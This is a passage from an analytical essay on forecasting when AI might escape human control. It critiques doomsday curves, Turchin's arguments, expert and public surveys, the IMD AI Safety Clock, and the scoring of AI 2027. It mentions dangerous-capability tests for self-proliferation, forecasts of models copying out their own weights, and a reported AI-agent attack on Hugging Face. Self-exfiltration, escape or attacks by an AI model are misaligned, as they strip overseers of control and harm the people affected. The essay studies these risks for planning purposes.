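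The most famous such date passed three weeks ago. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a paper in the journal *Science* with the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They had fitted a curve to estimates of world population over roughly two thousand years:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

In the formula, the population becomes infinite at 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. The curve assumes that people cooperate and invent, so a larger population is better at overcoming the limits on its growth. The table compares the formula with approximate United Nations estimates.

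| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The world's population stayed above the formula's prediction for more than 30 years after the paper came out, falling below it only in the mid-1990s. But the growth rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then declined, while the formula's rate kept rising. By the mid-1970s the actual rate was below the formula's, so someone who checked only the totals would have noticed the failure about 20 years late.

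The growth slowed because people had fewer children. The average fell from about five per woman in the early 1960s to a little over two today, as more women went to school and used contraception and fewer children died young. Greater wealth and knowledge had once sped up population growth, but now they slowed it. No amount of earlier population data would have revealed that this relationship would change.

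Forecasters of AI face the same difficulty. A curve that reaches infinity on a finite date must fail at some point, since nothing physical becomes infinite, and it can fail long before that date. This is a reason to watch for changes in the doubling time as well as whether the latest model is still near the line. It does not show that AI progress will slow down soon, and AI could become very dangerous well before it reached any limit.

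### Turchin's five lines of evidence

Turchin (2021), in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, uses hyperbolic growth as one of five arguments for an early date. Alexey Turchin, a researcher on global risks, published the first version in the journal *Futures* in 2019, under a milder title. The reviewers had recommended leaving out specific dates, in case they encouraged governments to pursue powerful AI. He estimates when the probability of dangerous AI reaches 10%, and not when it reaches 50%, because he thinks preparations should aim at the early tail. His evidence is as follows:

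- Hardware: specialised chips and larger budgets put computing power equivalent to a human brain within researchers' reach in the 2020s.
- Neural networks: their size and performance were growing quickly every year, and extending the trends gave roughly human-level performance around 2025.
- Expert polls: these gave about a 10% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, before 2030.
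- Hyperbolic growth: several models of long-run history point to a break between 2025 and 2030.
- The observer's place in time: people who think about AI today are probably living near the end of the period of AI research.

The last and strangest argument starts from Turchin's claim that the number of suitable observers, roughly the people involved in AI research, doubles every five to ten years. If this continues until the research suddenly ends, about half of all person-years of AI research will fall in the final five to ten years. Someone with no reason to think her own position unusual should therefore assume an even chance that she is in that final period. For a reader in 2021, this means an even chance that AI research ends by a date between 2026 and 2031.

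This calculation uses no information about computers. If the field had been doubling at the same rate in 1990, a researcher then could have used the same calculation to predict an end between 1995 and 2000. Most people who use the argument could still be right, but only if the field grows until it stops abruptly, so that most of them live near the end, when the field is largest. The field might instead level off or shrink. It might also end because AI safely takes over the research, which would not be a catastrophe.

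The five arguments would be much stronger together if they were independent. If each had an even chance of being badly wrong for its own reasons, the chance that all five were wrong would be one in 32. If they all depended on one assumption that had an even chance of being wrong, the chance would be one in two. Turchin calls his sources only "partly independent".

These arguments overlap considerably. Neural networks grew largely because researchers had better hardware and more money, so the first two arguments share a cause. The experts in the polls knew about both trends, and the number of AI researchers rose during the same boom. Hyperbolic models are the most independent, since they go back centuries, but the best-known curve of this type had failed long before Turchin wrote. That leaves perhaps two or three independent arguments of unequal quality.

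The arguments also give dates for different events, which are, in turn, enough computing power, networks that perform like people, AGI, a break in long-run history and the end of AI research. None of these matches Turchin's definition of dangerous AI, which covers an AI that can win most conflicts with people, an AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction, and a state that has merged its government with AI. An AI that helped a terrorist group make a virus would meet this definition, but that would be misuse rather than loss of control, because the AI would be doing what the group wanted.

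### What surveys ask people to date

Surveys don't need a formula, but their results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. Some questions were about when machines would outperform people at every task, and others were about when all occupations would be fully automatable. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports median dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording. The survey is also three years old.

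On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold, anyone can make a forecast and change it when news arrives. Metaculus scores its users on accuracy, while Manifold lets them bet with play money. Participants choose which questions to answer, so they are not a representative sample of experts or any other group. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects results from both platforms and warns that the specific months and years have limited precision. Its June 2026 edition predates the attack on Hugging Face.

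Fors Connolly and his colleagues asked Swedish adults whether AI would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control, and had those who answered yes choose the period in which they expected this to happen. They invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to take part between June and October 2024, and 1,026 did.

| Source | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
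| AI Impacts, 2023 | All occupations are fully automatable | 50% by 2116 |
| AI Digest, June 2026 | AGI | 27% before 2028, 49% before 2030, 57% before 2031 |
| AI Digest, June 2026 | "Rogue AI" emerges | 21% before 2031 |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues, 2024 | Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 9.5% of people say within ten years, 66% say never |

The last row gives shares of people, while the other rows give probabilities. The 9.5% is the share of Swedes who expect uncontrollable machines within ten years, not the probability they assign to it. Someone who thought the risk was 30% would presumably have answered no, and the researchers would have recorded her answer as "never". Of the third who expected such machines, about half chose a period within 15 years, or by about 2039.

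Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than expected AI to do all jobs as well as people (28%). They might have been thinking of an AI that could outwit everyone but could not do physical work, or they might not have thought much about the questions. The researchers say it is unclear how informed the answers were. Respondents who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence later, but the correlation was weak. The survey is useful evidence of what the public expected in 2024, which matters to politicians, but it is weak evidence of when AI will reach these levels.

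In June, the platforms' users thought AGI more likely than not before 2031, but they gave only about a one-in-five chance of a rogue AI by then. Their AGI date is therefore not a forecast of when people will lose control. Their estimates also varied widely across questions about rogue behaviour. They gave a 67% chance that AI models would replicate and survive in the wild by the end of 2029, but only a 16% chance that a leading model would copy out its own weights and run elsewhere by March 2027. They also gave a 21% chance that a loss of control would cause more than $100 million in damage by the end of this year. These events might be serious, but people could recover from at least some of them.

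Surveys can also use conditional questions, which separate one step of an argument from the rest. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute put such a question to eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting other events. Participants had to suppose that AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027, and then estimate the probability that AI progress would become more than three times as fast. This separates the feedback at the centre of the AI Futures Model from disagreements about when AI will match the researchers. Eighteen people are too few to settle the question, but a larger survey of the same design would be more useful than another poll about when AGI will arrive.

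### The AI Safety Clock

The *AI Safety Clock*, from the Swiss business school IMD, expresses the risk as minutes to midnight, like the Doomsday Clock for nuclear war. Midnight is the point at which uncontrolled AGI could cause significant harm. IMD staff decide where to set the hands after assessing how well AI reasons, how independently it acts and how far it can affect the physical world, as well as laws and companies' safety policies. They draw on more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, their own research and the opinions of outside experts.

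The clock started at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024 and stood at 18 by early September 2026. The 18-minute reading came with a review of the six months to March. IMD's reasons included the release of four major models within 25 days, the spread of AI agents in business and the Pentagon's push for military AI. IMD also took into account the European Union's new AI law.

These readings can't be reliably converted into a date, because IMD has never defined a minute. The clock moved 11 minutes in about 18 months. At that speed, the remaining 18 minutes would take another 29 months and midnight would fall around September 2028, but only if every minute represents the same amount of time or danger. The assessors could have put the first reading at 40 minutes or at 15 without contradicting any of their evidence, and the same calculation would then give a different date.

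The hands can also move backwards, because IMD expects effective regulation to slow or reverse them. A reading therefore combines how capable AI is with how well governments and companies are responding, so another reading of 18 minutes could describe weak AI with no rules or powerful AI with strict ones. If AI became much more capable in the same month that a strong treaty took effect, the clock might not move, even though AI had come closer to a particular capability threshold.

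IMD doesn't claim to predict when uncontrolled AGI will arrive, and compares attempts to do so to betting on a lottery that may not have a ticket. The public can use the clock to see which way a group of observers thinks the risk is moving. To turn it into a forecast, IMD would have to publish the weight it gives each indicator, say what level of AI ability midnight stands for, and show how quickly AI is approaching it.

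## How accurate these forecasts have been

Forecasts of when AI will fully escape human control can't be checked yet, because no one has observed it happen. Their accuracy can only be judged indirectly, from forecasts of developments that might lead up to it, such as benchmark scores, company revenue and the first useful AI agents. Some of those forecasts have been too fast and others too slow, and some forecasters have reversed their views twice in two years.

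### What a single outcome can show

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, and events she gives a 70% chance happen about seven times in ten. Checking this takes dozens of forecasts, because a single outcome is usually weak evidence. Suppose one forecaster gave a 10% chance that AI would gain a certain ability by the end of 2026, and another gave 30%. If AI does not gain it, the first had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 70%. Someone who had trusted them equally should now favour the first, but only by 56% to 44%.

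We learn more from an outcome when a forecaster was nearly certain. If AI does gain the ability, someone who had said 50% will have given that outcome 25 times the probability given by someone who had said 2%.

A permanent loss of control can happen only once, so no one can build up a record of predicting it. A record on smaller AI questions is the best substitute, but it contains fewer separate tests than it seems to. If AI in general improves faster than a forecaster expected, she will underestimate progress in mathematics, programming and hacking, all for the same reason.

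### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months estimating the chances of catastrophes and the speed of AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A Google DeepMind system reached that standard in July 2025, scoring 35 points out of 42.

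The institute found a similar error on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. The median forecast for the hard problems was 14%, but AI reached 33%.

The same tournament also produced long-range forecasts that nobody can score yet. The superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, and the experts' median was 2046 (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). To count as advanced, a single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer questions across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn a particular Atari game quickly. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

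After the teams discussed their reasons at length, the spread of estimates for advanced AI shrank by 38% among superforecasters but grew by 35% among AI experts. Agreement would not show that a group was right. Some answers also contradicted one another. In a survey afterwards, 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at one half or more, but 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years.

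Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on political and economic questions with short deadlines. Hadshar points out that there is little evidence of the same skill in technical fields such as AI, or over decades. A government therefore has good reason to ask them whether a ceasefire will hold until spring, but much less reason to rely on their forecasts of when an AI could escape human control.

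In a more recent comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) checked several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but still underestimated it. Todd's own forecasts for the end of 2026 were also too low, although critics had accused him of believing the industry's hype. Company leaders had slightly overestimated progress.

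Someone can also predict benchmark scores well and still be wrong about what they mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to expect higher benchmark scores too. But two people could predict the same scores and still disagree by decades about human-level AI if one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of real work, and no benchmark result alone will settle that disagreement. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued publicly that human-level AI is decades away.

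### Forecasts that were too fast

Turchin conceded in 2021 that some of the earliest predictions, for 2021 and 2022, "became clearly not true". He revisits Shakirov's 2016 forecast that AGI might appear between 2021 and 2026. Shakirov had extended the trend on ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, where the best programs' error rate had been halving every year. Turchin says the halving generally continued, but by his own figures the error fell from 7.8% in 2015 to 1.2% in 2020, which means it halved about every 22 months. The programs still overtook people on the test, but AGI did not follow in 2021. Shakirov's larger mistake was to treat progress in recognising photographs as a guide to general intelligence.

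A forecast that gives AGI a small chance of arriving by an early date can still be right if that date passes without AGI. Turchin used a poll of experts to find the date at which it implied a 5% chance of AGI, which was 2022. AGI did not arrive that year, but if the 5% was right, that result would be expected 19 times out of 20. A flat prediction that AGI would arrive in 2022 would have been wrong.

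The most detailed scoring of an AI scenario was done by the people who wrote it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the numbers in *AI 2027* with events and expressed each result as a pace, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half the predicted speed. The overall pace was about 65% in February. By July they thought it was more like 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them.

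The 65% pace depends a good deal on the choice of average. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* got it by averaging categories, such as benchmarks and computing power. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75%, and their median was 84%. The paper rejects those figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which is a sensible reason.

The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centres. The speed-up that AI gives to software research drives the rest of the scenario, and the authors themselves estimated it at only 17% of what they had predicted. The AI Futures Project replied that *AI 2027* had started from too high a value, because METR had not yet published its finding that AI tools slowed some programmers down. By late 2025, the speed-up was about what they had believed it to be early that year.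 One author also replied that AI companies' revenue had since risen above the scenario's prediction.

FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the scenario's timelines supplement, predicted that AI able to replace top programmers would take about three times as long to arrive as its co-writers expected.

Many of the scenario's qualitative predictions for 2025 held up. Coding agents took off, and they were impressive but unreliable. The authors expected one company to lead its rivals by three to nine months, but the actual lead was about two months or less. They predicted that China would merge its AI projects under the state in mid-2026, and they see no sign of this. They also expected the leading company to be secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees by then, but they doubt that any company is. These misses would also affect a forecast date for losing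 control, since a company in a close race has less time to pause.

In November, AI seemed to be speeding up progress more than *AI 2027* had predicted, though this was the measure on which the scenario had scored worst. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's investigation of Anthropic that AI was already accelerating progress as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. The February grade described 2025 correctly, as far as anyone knows, but readers who took it as proof that the scenario was too fast would have been badly prepared for the autumn.

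Several scorecards cover famous predictions, and their results depend on who does the grading:

- AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which has no named author, had settled five forecasts by August and counted one as correct, the Olympiad gold medal. The four misses were Hinton's claim that AI would replace radiologists, Amodei's that it would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year.
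- State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026), which grades its own forecasts, gave itself two hits, five partial hits and three misses for 2025. Its success rate is therefore 20% or 70%, depending on how the reader counts the partial hits.
- *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) examines a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.

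The ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, and bold dates attract attention, so its one-in-five figure doesn't show how accurate forecasters are in general. Graders can also disagree about the same events. The ledger lists Altman's forecast about agents as a miss, while Lifland and Kokotajlo judged their own prediction that AI would work more like an employee in 2025 to be fairly accurate.

The ledger's assessment of company leaders sounds harsher than Todd's because it counts a prediction that comes true four months late as a miss, while Todd treats it as a small error in timing. Todd suggests that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, readers should have expected it in six to 18, or one to three times as long. Applying the same rule to Amodei's forecast of 6–12 months for a swarm that could take over the internet gives a range from March 2027 to September 2029.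 Todd fitted this rule to past statements, and nobody has tested it on new ones.

### Forecasts of dangerous abilities

Forecasts of hacking and self-replication bear more directly on loss of control than forecasts of mathematics medals. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published such forecasts in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (getting copies of themselves running elsewhere) and reasoning about themselves, and found no strong dangerous abilities. Professional forecasters then predicted that models would first do well on the tests between 2025 and 2029, depending on the ability.

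The forecasters' early date for self-proliferation, late 2025, passed without any public report of an AI surviving on the internet by itself, and users of forecasting platforms still treated this as a future event in June 2026. The median date of 2027 has not arrived, so it is too soon to call the forecast wrong. AI hacking has advanced faster. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the early-warning level for its cybersecurity threshold, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But neither event is the test result the forecasters were asked to predict, so nobody can properly score their hacking forecasts either.

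Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used a formula instead of judgement. They estimated how quickly the newest models rise in a ranking based on which answers people prefer, and how a model's place in that ranking relates to its benchmark scores. They first tested several such methods on 38 existing models, using only earlier results to predict later ones. They forecast scores on programming tasks, the hacking problems in Cybench and a test of AI research.

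Their programming forecast is the easiest to check. They predicted that by the beginning of 2026, a model running in simple software would solve 54% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, and the best agents would solve 87%. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80.9%. The same model solved about 74% in simple software. The forecast was therefore a little too high for the best agents and far too low for models in simple software. The researchers had expected good supporting software to add 33 percentage points, but it added about seven.

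That error matters for safety because fewer people can use a dangerous ability that needs elaborate software than one that comes with the model. A forecast of the top score alone would have seemed nearly right, and the error would have gone unnoticed.

### How the medians moved

The table shows how three forecasts of AGI have changed since 2021. The figures for Kokotajlo and Lifland come mainly from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as top experts at almost all mental work. Metaculus uses a different definition, so the columns are more useful for seeing how each forecast changed than for comparing forecasters.

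| Date of forecast | Metaculus | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2049 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2037 | 2029, then 2027 by December | 2050 |
| 2023 | 2033 | 2027 | |
| January 2024 | | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | | |
| November 2026 | | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 (all authors) | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 (all authors) |

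The April 2026 dates come from applying the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo reported. The last Metaculus date comes from the platform's own list of questions, and there is no later reading for the months up to December. The annual figures are also rough. Hadshar gives 2040 for Metaculus's stricter AGI question on 31 October 2022, three years later than the table's figure for 2022.

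Kokotajlo's record lists his November 2020 median for AGI as 2030, but in the quotation behind that entry, he gave a 50% chance that "the point of no return will happen by 2030". A few months earlier, he had argued that that point could come well before the AI takeover people imagine. Anyone scoring his forecasts in 2031 would first have to decide whether he had been predicting AGI or the point of no return.

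Metaculus's date moved 16 years closer between 2021 and 2023, then about one year closer over the next three years. The early shift is a bad sign, because a well-calibrated forecaster can't predict whether her next revision will be earlier or later. If forecasters could see that their date kept moving in the same direction, they should have moved it further at once.

There is also a limit to how much a good forecaster's probability should move around. If she starts at p and eventually learns the answer, the squares of all her changes should add up on average to

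p(1 − p)

For a forecast that starts at 50%, the limit is 0.25. Going up to 80% and back to 50% adds 0.18, and doing it twice brings the total to 0.36, which is over the limit. One person might exceed the limit by bad luck, but a group that exceeds it regularly is overreacting to news. Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians are too coarse for this test, which needs a running probability for one fixed event.

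The forecasters moved to earlier dates in April 2026 in response to new evidence. METR had revised its tests and measured new models that continued the fast trend. Lifland says he moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he had spent time with people who expected AGI sooner, and he can't remember any other reason. His move from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025 was partly to correct mistakes in his own model. Ryan Greenblatt, whose opinion Kokotajlo takes seriously, also moved to a later date that summer. At the time, he thought AI would need a trend-breaking breakthrough to fully automate its own research before 2028.

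Most of these changes were reasonable when the forecasters made them, but their size shows how little evidence supported each date. In January Lifland expected AGI in 2035. By November he and his colleagues gave at least a 35% chance that it would arrive before 2028. The biggest single reason for the change was METR's report on one company. Since one report could change the forecast this much, the January date was not firm enough to plan around.

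The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported in January that the AI Futures Project had delayed its timeline by about three years and now expected superintelligence in 2034. The group objected that this compared two different kinds of estimate. The old figure was the most likely year, while the new one came from running the model on the median value of each of Lifland's assumptions. The most likely year can be well before the median if a forecaster also sees a good chance of a very late date. Three years was about right by coincidence, since Kokotajlo's median had moved by two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half.

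The assumption behind the forecasts also changed. Since August they have assumed that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, which only some of the authors assumed before. If governments or companies slow AI down in 2027, a forecast of AGI that year will be neither right nor wrong, and people will argue about what would have happened otherwise.

### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

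Some of the error in a forecast date comes from the formula used to calculate it. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. He mainly criticized a version in which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before.

If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the curve reaches infinity after 45 months. Going from a horizon of one hour to 2,000 hours takes 31 months. Starting a million times lower, at a few thousandths of a second, takes 43 months. The lower start adds only one year, whereas it would add seven and a half years if the doubling time stayed constant. The measurable part of the calculation, the ability of today's AI, therefore hardly affects the date. titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's past measurements badly and that there was too little justification for choosing it.

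Lifland agreed with some of the criticisms and promised to change the model's write-up, but he disagreed with titotal about method. He argued for an accelerating curve because an AI that can do any task a person can do, however long, has an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. This is a fair argument that growth must speed up at some stage if AI is to get there, but it doesn't show that the acceleration has begun or that 10% is the right amount. The AI Futures Project has since said that people strongly disagree about this acceleration and that the disagreement can lead to vastly different predictions. Partly for that reason, it now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

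Lifland had already allowed for mistakes he didn't know about. In April 2025 he expected AI to match the best programmers in 2030, later than the model's date. In August 2026 he thought that allowance had been right, and he made a smaller one for the new model, again towards later dates. Three months later, news from Anthropic suggested that the new model's dates were too late. Unknown mistakes can make a model's dates too early or too late, so they are a reason to widen a forecast in both directions.

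### Errors that come from public data

A better formula would not correct errors in its input data. Hidden models tend to make a forecast date too late, but a delayed evaluation can make it too early, as METR's late finding about programmers did for *AI 2027*.

A forecaster may also rely on one study because no other exists. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, built a well-known model of when AI would transform the economy. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario. He says she was close on spending and the price of computing power. But she assumed that training methods would become 30% more efficient each year, relying mainly on one paper about an older image-recognition system, and he puts the true figure at 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to about a fourfold gain, and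 200% to a 243-fold one. Cotra had said she was least sure of this number.

When developers measure themselves, a constant bias distorts forecasts less than a changing one. Anthropic's staff reported a rise from 1.25 to 4 over seven months, which means the gain above 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. If staff always claim twice the true gain, the present level is wrong but the doubling time is still right. If they were accurate at first but came to claim three times the true gain as their enthusiasm grew, the true gain rose only from 0.25 to 1, doubling every three and a half months. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because Anthropic publishes the staff's answers but no check on them.

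Even a benchmark that AI has not yet maxed out may measure the wrong kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author underestimated AI's time horizon on programming tasks that are easy to check. He had expected it to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thinks it is around 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100. On typical tasks inside AI companies, the time horizon seems to be only a half to a third as long as on METR's. Depending on which tasks matter for control, the same model could be years ahead of METR's graph or several months behind it.

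Forecasters also take one another's views into account. Teams in the 2022 tournament argued for earlier dates partly because other people's forecasts had moved earlier, and they cited Cotra's model. Kokotajlo gives some weight to researchers at AI companies who keep saying that automated research is near, and his August doubling time partly reflects the views of Lifland and Greenblatt. Listening to well-informed people is sensible, but it means that a new forecast may partly repeat earlier ones.

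This makes agreement look stronger than it is. If n forecasts each have the same amount of error, and any two of the errors have a correlation of r, together they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasts. Five forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.2. Kokotajlo was struck in August that his tracking of *AI 2027* agreed with the three methods of dating the automated coder. He had not calculated the three results in advance, which counts for something. But he had picked the inputs for all three himself, and he and his colleagues admit that they might unconsciously have chosen values that confirmed what they already thought.

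### How precise a date can be

The campaign clock that runs out on 9 October 2027 takes its date from *AI 2027*, which came out 30 months earlier. If events move at 90% of the scenario's pace, the deadline becomes January 2028. At 58%, the lowest of the averages in February's grading, it becomes July 2029. If AI is instead five months ahead, as the November estimate suggests, it becomes May 2027. *AI 2027*'s own gradings from a single year therefore spread the deadline over more than two years, even assuming that the scenario leads to a loss of control. They are too imprecise to support a specific day or month, and the year could be 2027, 2028 or 2029.

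The further ahead a forecast reaches, the less precise it should be. For a score on an existing benchmark a few months ahead, forecasters can reasonably name a quarter or a half-year, although the 2.3% for the Olympiad shows that even near-term results can surprise good forecasters. For AI that takes over its own research, a range of several years is more honest, because the people who study the question most closely have moved their dates by two years or more within 12 months. Forecasters should also state the probabilities, the date of their newest data, and whether they assume that nobody slows development, so that others can score their forecasts.

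Forecasting when people could lose control of AI requires all of that, plus estimates of what the AI would try to do and whether people could stop it. Nobody has a scored record of forecasting either one. When a forecaster names a month, it is the output of a formula. Public data can't establish even the most likely year, though they might support the claim that people could lose control within a few years.

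## Which date should count as the deadline

A forecast that gives probabilities for a range of dates can help a government decide when to act, even if it is too imprecise to name a year. News reports usually quote the median date. Some writers on AI risk think safety plans should use a much earlier date, by which there is only a 5% or 10% chance that the event has happened. This choice can move a deadline by years, even among people who agree about how fast AI is improving.

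### The case for the early tail

Turchin compares AI to a bridge. The people responsible for a bridge need to know the earliest time it might collapse, because knowing the average time would leave them unprepared in half of all cases. Applied to AI, the argument has five steps:

1. If AI escapes human control before people have prepared, they cannot undo the harm.
2. Preparations that finish after that point do no good.
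3. A plan that is ready only on the median date has an even chance of being too late.
4. An even chance of permanent harm is far too high.
5. Planners should therefore decide what chance of being too late they can accept, and be ready by the matching date.

Most of the disagreement is about the first step. The third is arithmetic, and few people who accept the first would reject the fourth. Turchin assumes that any superintelligence with the wrong aims would be a global catastrophe, though he concedes that human-level AI might take years to become that dangerous. If people could recover from an early failure, as they do from most accidents, planning for the median would be much less reckless.

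The "earliest time" also has to be defined by a probability, because there is some tiny chance that AI could pass beyond human control tomorrow. Turchin used a 2017 poll of AI experts that implied the chance of human-level AI was rising by about 1.25 percentage points a year, or 0.003 percentage points a day. The physicist Adrian Kent had argued in 2004 that even the smallest risk of a global catastrophe is unacceptable, and by that standard a 0.003% chance tomorrow is already too high. But nobody can do much about AI by tomorrow, and Turchin thought that a rushed ban would probably fail and damage slower work on safety. He settled on 5% as the highest chance planners should accept, although his main claim uses 10%, and he didn't derive either number.

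Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, applies the same reasoning to a treaty. In *AI Risk timelines* (2026), he argues that the world should treat the 10% date for AGI as the deadline for a global ban on superintelligence. In January he put that date in 2026. He expects AGI to automate AI research and lead rapidly to superintelligence, which nobody would yet know how to control and which would probably kill everyone. Four years earlier, in *AGI x-risk timelines* (2022), he had used the 10% date as the deadline for making AI safe, without mentioning a treaty. Turchin thought a ban impossible, because states see AI as a weapon, and preferred to concentrate research in one United Nations laboratory. People who agree on the date may therefore still differ on what has to be ready by then.

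Colbourn took his 10% from a page of combined forecasts. Their 80% interval began in 2027, which leaves about a 10% chance of an earlier arrival. He acknowledged that other forecasts would put the 10% date in 2027. The year has four weeks left, and governments have not agreed on a treaty.

The date also refers to AGI, not a catastrophe. One reader objected that the forecasting questions behind such dates are based on answering exam questions, playing a video game and holding a convincing conversation, none of which shows that an AI could endanger anyone. Colbourn replied that a single system able to do all of these could probably do most human work, including AI research, and that the point of no return would probably follow soon after. That is possible, but it adds another uncertain step. In 2022 he cited a survey of people working on AI risk, whose median estimate of the existential risk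 from AI not doing what its makers intended was 30%. If 30% were also the chance that an early AGI led to catastrophe, a 10% chance of AGI by a given date would mean only a 3% chance of AGI that leads to catastrophe by then. Colbourn noted that the survey had not covered early AGI, for which the figure would presumably be higher.

### The rule and a worked example

Let F(t) be the probability that the point of no return comes by date t, p the chance of being too late that a government will accept, and L the lead time. The deadline D is then the date for which

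F(D + L) = p

To find the deadline, the government takes the date by which the forecast probability reaches p and subtracts the lead time. Suppose the remedy takes three years, and a forecaster gives a 10% chance that the point of no return comes by the end of 2027, a 25% chance by the end of 2029 and a 50% chance by the end of 2033.

| Accepted chance of being too late | Forecast reaches it | Deadline for starting | Position on 4 December 2026 |
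|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | End of 2027 | End of 2024 | Almost two years late |
| 25% | End of 2029 | End of 2026 | Four weeks left |
| 50% | End of 2033 | End of 2030 | Four years left |

Three ministers who all believed this forecast could disagree about whether they were already late, because each accepted a different level of risk. The forecast's numbers are invented, but two of them resemble a real forecast. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, Metaculus users in February 2026 gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Nobody has a comparable forecast for the point of no return.

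The formula can also be used to calculate the risk for a given start date. If the government starts now, the remedy takes effect at the end of 2029, with a 25% chance of being too late. If it waits another year, that chance rises to about 31%, assuming that the probability grows evenly between 2029 and 2033. If it starts now and finishes in one year instead of three, the chance falls to 10%. These comparisons are more useful than the deadline because they show how much a delay raises the risk and how much a faster procedure lowers it. They also show why missing a deadline is no reason to give up. The minister who accepted only a 10% risk is almost two years late, but a remedy started today still has a 75% chance of working in time.

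Colbourn's version leaves out L. He wants the treaty in place by the 10% date, so negotiations would have had to start well before 2026.

### How long measures take

Past cases give some idea of the lead time, though each depends on when the counting starts.

| Measure | Start | First effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforcement powers over general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
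| Illinois's SB 315, independent audits | Signature, July 2026 | January 2028 | 18 months |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspections | First talks, November 1981 | July 1988 | 6 years 7 months |
| UK Coronavirus Act | Introduction, 19 March 2020 | 25 March 2020 | 6 days |

The EU's law entered into force in August 2024, but the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until two years later. Lawmakers added the specific rules for these models while negotiating the original proposal, so those rules took less than the full five years.

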